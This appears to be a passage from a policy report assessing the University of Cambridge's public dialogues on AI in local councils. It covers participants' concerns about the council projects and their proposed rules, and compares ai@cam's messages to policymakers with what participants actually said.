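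Early repairs can reduce the total amount of work. Peter Campbell, head of housing at South Cambridgeshire District Council, told the University of Cambridge that when a roof fails, water also damages the rest of the property. Preventing enough of this damage would eventually shrink the backlog, but the council would first have to pay for preventive repairs on top of the existing ones, and participants doubted that it could.

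PRISM might also help tenants who never report anything. Campbell's staff already prioritise home visits to people they have had no contact with, but they don't have the resources to visit everybody. The council does lack information about these tenants, and better data could help it decide who to visit first.

Campbell gave another example that is closer to what participants wanted. In a previous job, he introduced route-planning software that let the same staff do more repairs, raising their daily visits from six to eight. PRISM, by contrast, would identify additional repairs for staff to do.

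Some participants also asked how the council would decide which vulnerable tenants to help first. Campbell imagines two identical homes, each with a cracked outside wall, one occupied by a family who are out all day and the other by a housebound disabled person. He would use the tool to help the housebound person first, which makes sense when money is short. But when the discussion turned to keeping people with respiratory problems out of mouldy homes, one participant objected that nobody should live in them. Better targeting could make poor housing easier for a council to manage without getting rid of it.

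Participants suggested comparing the number of repairs and tenants' satisfaction before and after PRISM was introduced. This is a better test than the accuracy of its predictions, because a council could receive accurate warnings and still leave the homes unrepaired. Participants also wanted prospective tenants to be able to see a property's repair history.

### Why the planning tools had an easier time

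MAPLE and SHIFT mostly avoid the capacity problem because they speed up work the council already has to do, whereas each warning from PRISM adds to the backlog. MAPLE reduces the backlog by processing maps.

The information is also less sensitive. One participant called MAPLE "a data project and not a human project". SHIFT deals with answers that housebuilders and developers give as part of their jobs, and participants liked the idea of letting these respondents correct the AI's summaries.

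But participants feared that officers would become complacent about checking the system's output if it seemed accurate, and that future officers would never learn to process maps themselves. This is a serious weakness in the co-pilot idea, because people often learn to spot mistakes by doing the routine work that AI would take over.

People affected by the housing projects may have little choice about using the service. Many participants questioned whether vulnerable tenants would explicitly agree to PRISM using their data. The researchers plan to use anonymised data, and the results should not identify any named person. However, the University of Cambridge reports that the data will include rent arrears and logs of tenants' contact with the council, and that the map will highlight poor-quality buildings where a vulnerable person lives. An officer with an address could presumably look up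 the tenant, so anonymising the data may not prevent the labelling that participants disliked.

South Cambridgeshire District Council says the work on vulnerable tenants produces an "engagement score" and a prioritised contact list, and that staff make all the decisions. ai@cam does not mention a score in its account of what participants discussed. Some participants would probably have objected to one, since a score that affects who gets a call is very close to a label.

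Others were happy for organisations to know about their needs. One participant appreciated that her bank recognised her phone number and spoke to her slowly and clearly. She knew the bank had this information and benefited from it on every call, whereas a tenant with a risk score might never know about it or see any benefit.

In the Camden project, participants were particularly worried about bias in the historical data. If a council penalises people for rejecting homes, some will accept unsuitable ones. These may then look like good matches in the records, and a model could learn to repeat them. Removing names would not solve this. Participants suggested asking sociologists and inclusion experts to examine the data, and wanted the system to explain its suggestions so that bidders could correct its assumptions. A single mother, for instance, might care most about living near her own mother,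 who could help with childcare.

### What had changed since November

Many participants had used AI more between the two workshops, and some described astonishing time savings. They had also felt pressure to use it for everything, whether or not it was suitable. Some now thought that councils should consider whether they needed AI at all before replacing work that people already did well.

In November, participants knew that AI used a lot of energy. By May they were more concerned about its energy and water use, and they applied these concerns to individual projects. They expected PRISM to be energy intensive and asked whether the council could connect its existing databases instead. For SHIFT, some asked whether existing software would be enough.

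Job losses had worried people from the beginning, although many also thought AI could create jobs in checking, monitoring and cyber security. In May they focused more on young people and entry-level work. One participant thought a graduate would much prefer a job processing maps to "ending up back in Tesco". Another pointed out that the council could have hired someone to deal with the backlog. Participants also wanted councils to offer a way forward to long-serving staff whose work AI took over.

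Greater efficiency does not have to mean fewer jobs, especially where there is a backlog. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning expects staff to spend the time they save with MAPLE on checking, analysis and professional judgement, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). The assessment does not discuss future recruitment, which was the participants' main concern.

Many participants also worried about depending on large American technology firms. They had expected something like ChatGPT, so MAPLE's small scale and low energy use surprised them. They were reassured that the fly-tipping project used open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, and would keep its data on local hard drives.

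This answered some objections but not others. One participant feared that a council employee could misuse footage of children or of women escaping domestic violence. Storing the footage locally doesn't remove that risk, though the project's plan to blur faces and number plates would reduce it. A small, energy-efficient map tool could still replace a trainee. The projects also may not all be as modest as MAPLE. SHIFT would draft questionnaires and interpret written answers, which are typical tasks for a large language model. ai@cam does not specify in its descriptions what kind of model SHIFT will use, and its report includes no energy figures for any of the six projects.

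### Whether the projects changed in response

ai@cam says in *The next phase of the AI conversation* (July 2026) that participants' discussions "informed the projects as they developed". It does not give an example of a design that changed, and no later publication appears to give one. In November 2026, ai@cam's project pages *MAPLE* and *Deep Learning for Fly-tipped Waste Detection* still described the tools in almost the same words as the July report. The university's article on PRISM does not mention the dialogue.

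Greater Cambridge Shared Planning completed its equality assessments on 29 May, two weeks after the workshop. In the assessment for MAPLE, it recorded its research into the effects on different groups as "None" and said consultation was not required because it was automating an internal process. Participants had suggested sending maps back to applicants to check the AI's work, but the assessment includes no plan for this. It does include testing with staff at the end of 2026 and training in early 2027, which fits what participants wanted.

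Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) for SHIFT includes plans for accessible design and for testing with people outside the council. Both plans also match participants' wishes, but this is weak evidence that participants influenced them, because the assessment does not refer to the dialogue and accessibility is a standard subject for such a document.

In July 2026, South Cambridgeshire District Council's *Equality Impact Assessments* listed documents for only two of the projects, MAPLE and SHIFT, which had caused participants the least concern. It listed none for PRISM, fly-tipping detection or the work on vulnerable tenants. The council may publish the others later, and its partners may have done their own assessments.

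Researchers may have changed their plans after talking to participants but not published the details. The projects are also unfinished, and the planning service does not expect to implement MAPLE until May 2027. ai@cam plans a public showcase of the results, where the teams could explain which suggestions they adopted or rejected.

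## The rules participants wanted and what ai@cam told policymakers

Participants in both dialogues wanted enforceable rules. In 2024 they directed most of their demands at national government and technology companies. Participants in the local government dialogue made more specific demands, which were about councils. ai@cam has summarised these views for policymakers several times since October 2024. Its summaries mostly match the reports, but two messages from July 2026 go beyond the evidence.

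### The 2024 guardrails

The 2024 workshops ended with a discussion of what had to happen for AI in public services to benefit society. All the groups thought that AI increasingly influenced everyday life and that the public knew very little about it. According to Harris and colleagues, participants wanted the government and AI developers to improve public knowledge of AI. They wanted schools to teach children how AI works and how to protect themselves from harm, and teachers to get enough training to keep up with their pupils. They also wanted public information campaigns to explain who provides an AI system, what data it collects and how to opt out.

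Education would not be enough, because participants had little trust in the government or the technology industry. Many thought weak regulation let large companies develop AI in their own interests. A Cambridge participant thought the real danger was big companies having all the power and called fears of robots taking over a distraction, saying "it's not the Terminator we should be scared of".

Every group therefore called for independent regulators in each sector, with the power to impose restrictions and not just publish guidelines. The regulators would write a code of ethics, check for bias, and make clear who was responsible for mistakes and what the penalties were. Their members would include ordinary citizens, including children and young people, and representatives of government, business, universities, charities and public-sector staff. Participants wanted businesses involved for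 their technical knowledge, but a company that helps run its own regulator could weaken it, and the report does not explain how participants would have prevented this.

Many participants also wanted laws to stop companies from putting profit ahead of the quality of services. They wanted public services to keep any savings from AI, competition law to be strong enough to deal with monopolies, and companies never to use personal data from public services for commercial gain. This last rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because a firm that charges a council to transcribe social workers' visits makes money by processing personal data, and participants probably didn't want to ban that. They may have been thinking of companies that sell the data or use it to develop other products.

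Participants were more flexible about sharing data between public services. Consent and confidentiality were the starting point, but many thought the rules should depend on the context. For example, sharing records across the health system could speed up decisions in an emergency. Some also thought that helping households in fuel poverty mattered more than keeping all energy data confidential. The Cambridgeshire participants later set a red line against using anyone's data without consent, with no such exceptions.

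Participants were also alarmed by how much personal data AI would bring together. They wanted strong security, back-up plans in case an essential system failed, and new laws against using AI for fraud and impersonation.

ai@cam's policy brief *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (2024) explains that since 2021 the government has expected each regulator to develop suitable AI rules for its own sector. Participants wanted stronger enforcement and a role for the public as well. By May 2024, thirteen regulators had told ministers how they were responding to AI, but ai@cam found few examples of enforcement in their replies. Regulators were also short of money. In 2023 the previous government committed £10 million to improve their AI capabilities, compared with £100 million for the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

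### The 2026 ethical framework

Participants in the local government dialogue developed an ethical framework for councils. They borrowed its four-part structure from Human-Oriented AI, one of the projects they were discussing, and filled it with their own demands.

The first part, on public value, is about proving that AI helps. Participants wanted councils to compare services before and after introducing AI, and to find out whether residents' lives had improved. They also wanted councils to reinvest any savings in staff and services. One participant suggested that if AI saved the work of two people in social housing, the council should move the equivalent of two posts to frontline services. Participants suggested using council tax bills to explain how much money AI had saved and where it had gone.

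Savings would be easiest to spend elsewhere where AI removes the need for a whole job. If AI saves a planning officer ten minutes on each map, the council still has to pay the officer's salary. A council short of money may also need any savings to keep its existing services running.

The ethics part starts with whether a task needs AI at all. It then covers protecting and creating jobs, retraining staff, removing bias and giving residents a choice about dealing with AI. Many participants did not accept that job losses or tight budgets were inevitable.

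Participants' most specific demands were about governance. Some suggested a binding charter for AI in local government, with principles that an incoming party could not alter. No charter could be completely permanent, since Parliament can repeal a law and a new council can usually change its predecessor's policies. But a charter could make changes slower and more visible, for instance by requiring a public consultation first.

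Participants agreed that a named human must be responsible for any decision or action involving AI, and that residents needed a clear way to challenge mistakes and get them put right. In its summary, ai@cam refers instead to a named person for each application of AI, who could be someone different. For example, if PRISM, the repairs-prediction tool, wrongly rated a roof as sound and a housing officer postponed the repair, the officer would have made the decision, but somebody else might be in charge of PRISM. The tenant would need to know which of them to complain to.

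Participants also wanted councils to publish what had gone wrong with AI and what they had done about it. One wanted a place on the council's website showing which parts of a process used AI, so that residents could tell a computer's error from a person's. Another warned that councils could very easily bury things in an agenda, because nobody read it and there was no local journalism any more. Participants therefore wanted councils to take the information to residents, including at local events.

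On data and infrastructure, participants clearly agreed that councils should store and process data in the UK, under UK law. One participant expected an American company to offer councils something "better and cheaper" one day, and wanted the rule in place before that happened. The rule could therefore require a council to pay more for a worse product, leaving less money for services. The requirement about UK law matters as much as the location, because an American company with a data centre in Britain may still have to obey American authorities.

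Many participants doubted that councils could afford good enough security for such sensitive data. Several wanted to see the information a council held about them, and to correct or withdraw it. Records are fairly easy to correct or delete in a database, but a model already trained on them may need retraining.

ai@cam says the framework will help shape the next stage of the six projects. It does not bind any council, and participants did not cost their demands or put them in order of importance.

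### A regulator that people would trust

Some participants in the local government dialogue wanted an independent body to audit councils' use of AI and enforce standards. One said councils would otherwise be "marking their own homework". But participants also distrusted existing independent regulators such as Ofwat, for water, and Ofgem, for energy, which they felt had been ineffective and were not accountable to the public.

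Many participants thought public membership would help, and suggested committees of council departments, researchers, AI developers and members of the public with a broad range of backgrounds, ages and needs. One participant described a permanent committee that included people from local wards with no party allegiance. It would pay members with lived experience so that taking part did not leave them worse off.

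Public members could make a regulator more accountable, because they would see how it reached its decisions and could object. They would do less to make it effective, since that also takes legal powers, enough staff and the willingness to confront a council or a supplier. Public members would probably depend on specialists to explain the technology, and some of those specialists might be the developers whose work they were supposed to judge.

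Still, the 2024 participants had suggested something very similar more than a year earlier. Two separate groups proposed regulators with real powers and public members, so the idea probably has some appeal beyond the people who attended.

### Trust in the University

Participants were much more positive about universities. In 2024 they wanted universities to give regulators impartial evidence. In 2026, according to ai@cam, they particularly valued the University of Cambridge's independence from government and from companies with financial motives. They also appreciated its expertise and how it brought researchers, councils and residents together. But they thought people outside the University were needed to balance academic priorities.

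This praise is weak evidence of wider trust, because it came in an exercise that the University's own AI mission had commissioned.

The University's independence also has limits. A government ministry funds the Accelerator, and Lawrence's professorship is named after DeepMind, Google's AI company. In the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he also introduces himself as chief scientist of the AI firm Trent AI. He has still criticised the industry, telling the same committee of MPs that the big technology corporations were clearly not aligned with citizens' interests. But participants needed to know about such connections to judge the University's independence properly, and ai@cam's account of the discussion does not mention whether they knew.

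### The first messages to policymakers

ai@cam published its first messages in October 2024, during the review that led to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. ai@cam reported that participants wanted AI to be a co-pilot, public benefit to drive its adoption, and robust governance to provide checks and balances. This is a fair summary. Public education is not one of the three messages, but ai@cam discusses it later in the same article.

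Two days later, ai@cam said the findings suggested a "roadmap" for policymakers. That word is too strong, because the discussion was short and participants did not work out what the government should do first or how much it would cost.

ai@cam had promised to use the findings in its Policy Lab, which connects researchers with policymakers. The clearest example is the policy brief from December 2024. In it, ai@cam passes on the demand for independent bodies with the power to govern AI in different sectors. Its own recommendation is milder. As a starting point, it wants a detailed analysis of where regulators' responsibilities overlap and where there are gaps.

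This is a sensible first step, especially when regulators have little money. The government needs to know which powers regulators lack before it can provide them. But ai@cam also presents the analysis as a way to reduce risks for investors, whereas participants mainly wanted regulators to restrain companies. A minister could follow the recommendation without giving any regulator new powers or public members.

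In the brief, ai@cam acknowledges that earlier public dialogues had less impact because there was no lasting way to connect them to research or policy. It suggests longer-term citizens' assemblies as a possible solution. The local government dialogue, which was linked to the Accelerator, was a smaller step in the same direction.

In December 2025, less than four weeks after the first Cambridgeshire workshop, ai@cam said residents expected councils to focus on real needs, keep humans in meaningful control and test AI before using it more widely. They expected councils to name the person responsible for each system and explain what happens to any savings. This closely follows the participants' views. ai@cam also points out that some of their wishes conflict. For example, residents want joined-up services but worry about councils sharing their data inappropriately.

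The article leaves out independent regulation and the participants' request for concrete measures to protect council jobs. The first omission is understandable in advice to councils, since a council can't create its own independent regulator. But councils decide what happens to their staff, and job losses were one of the participants' main worries.

### From whether to where

In July 2026, ai@cam said that people were now asking where AI was the right tool and how it would improve services, and were "no longer asking whether local government should use AI".

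Participants' questions about the six projects support the second half of this message. But there is little evidence that they had stopped asking whether councils should use AI at all. According to ai@cam's interim report, most had already accepted councils using AI, with conditions, in November 2025. If anything, some were more sceptical by May 2026, and the participant who wanted to refuse AI altogether was clearly still asking whether councils should use it.

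A poll from the month of the first workshop suggests that many people outside the dialogue had not accepted AI in public services either. Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults from 19 to 21 November 2025 for *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, published by Nesta, a research and innovation foundation. Nesta reports that 41% leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven" and should not be used in the public sector, while 29% leaned towards the alternative, that AI can have a transformative effect and should be widely adopted.

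The choice was crude because someone who thought AI was promising but needed more testing would not fit well into either group, and many dialogue participants held roughly that view. People were also less hostile when asked about some specific services. In healthcare, 38% supported using AI and 31% opposed it. In policing and criminal justice, 28% supported it and 38% opposed it, which fits the 2024 participants' caution about this area.

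Some of Nesta's other findings support ai@cam's approach. After deliberating on a note-taking tool like Magic Notes, 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using it, even though more people in the poll opposed AI in social care than supported it. In the poll, 52% leaned towards requiring public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, while 20% preferred to leave the decision to experts. Nesta runs its own process for involving the public in assessing AI tools, so it has an interest in this result.

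The poll took place eight months before ai@cam's announcement, and opinions may have changed since. Even so, the dialogue supports only the claim that people who spend several days learning about AI in council services mostly ask where it would be useful, while ai@cam applied this to people in general.

### AI as public infrastructure

The other new message in July 2026 was that AI should be public infrastructure. After describing participants' views on local development, open methods and reinvested savings, ai@cam wrote that "in other words" participants were asking it to think of AI as public infrastructure. The phrase appears to be ai@cam's own. The full report uses "public infrastructure" only in a suggestion that PRISM could help maintain buildings such as hospitals and schools.

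ai@cam was already using similar language. In the 2024 policy brief it called for a "public infrastructure for innovation", by which it meant things like shared computing facilities and access to data. ai@cam's *Policy Lab* page describes a report warning that dependence on foreign AI could leave Britain unable to make its own strategic choices. In April 2026, Lawrence (2026), in *AI Policy's Missing Half*, argued that policymakers should treat public trust, transparency and accountability as "adoption infrastructure". So participants' worries about American companies fitted an argument that ai@cam had already been making.

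The comparison with public infrastructure captures some of what participants wanted, since they cared about who controlled the technology and whether councils could become dependent on a distant supplier. But infrastructure is usually permanent, and participants wanted councils to be able to abandon AI systems that did not work. They also wanted staff to keep the skills to run services without AI. Water and energy are already public infrastructure, and participants thought their regulators had failed, so giving AI the same status would not guarantee that it was looked after well.

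ai@cam deserves credit for making its interpretations easy to check. It published both reports in full, and the 2024 appendices include participants' poll answers and the plan for the day. The 2026 report includes serious objections to projects that ai@cam was funding. ai@cam also returned to many of the same residents and let them question the researchers directly. An organisation that only wanted approval could have avoided all of this.

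### Whether the government took any notice

Searches of government documents and parliamentary evidence found no reference to either dialogue. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted the plan's recommendations in his foreword to the UK Government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and wrote that "this race is speeding up". ai@cam had hoped the plan would connect AI more closely to what the public needed.

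Lawrence did not mention the dialogues when he gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 14 April 2026, or in his article about the hearing two weeks later, although ai@cam had already published the interim results. He told MPs that the government needed to listen to citizens and that talk of an AI race distracted it from their problems. His example was a planning project with South Cambridgeshire District Council that cost about £20,000. The MPs mainly asked about business and international competition, which may explain why he left the dialogues out.

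One of his recommendations did match what participants wanted in 2024. He urged the government to support the Competition and Markets Authority in using its existing powers over large technology companies. But his main reason was to make room for smaller British businesses, and he did not attribute the idea to the public.

The findings may have reached councils more directly. Observers from local government attended the Cambridgeshire workshops, and council staff are working on the six projects. It is unclear whether any council has written the participants' demands into its own AI policy.
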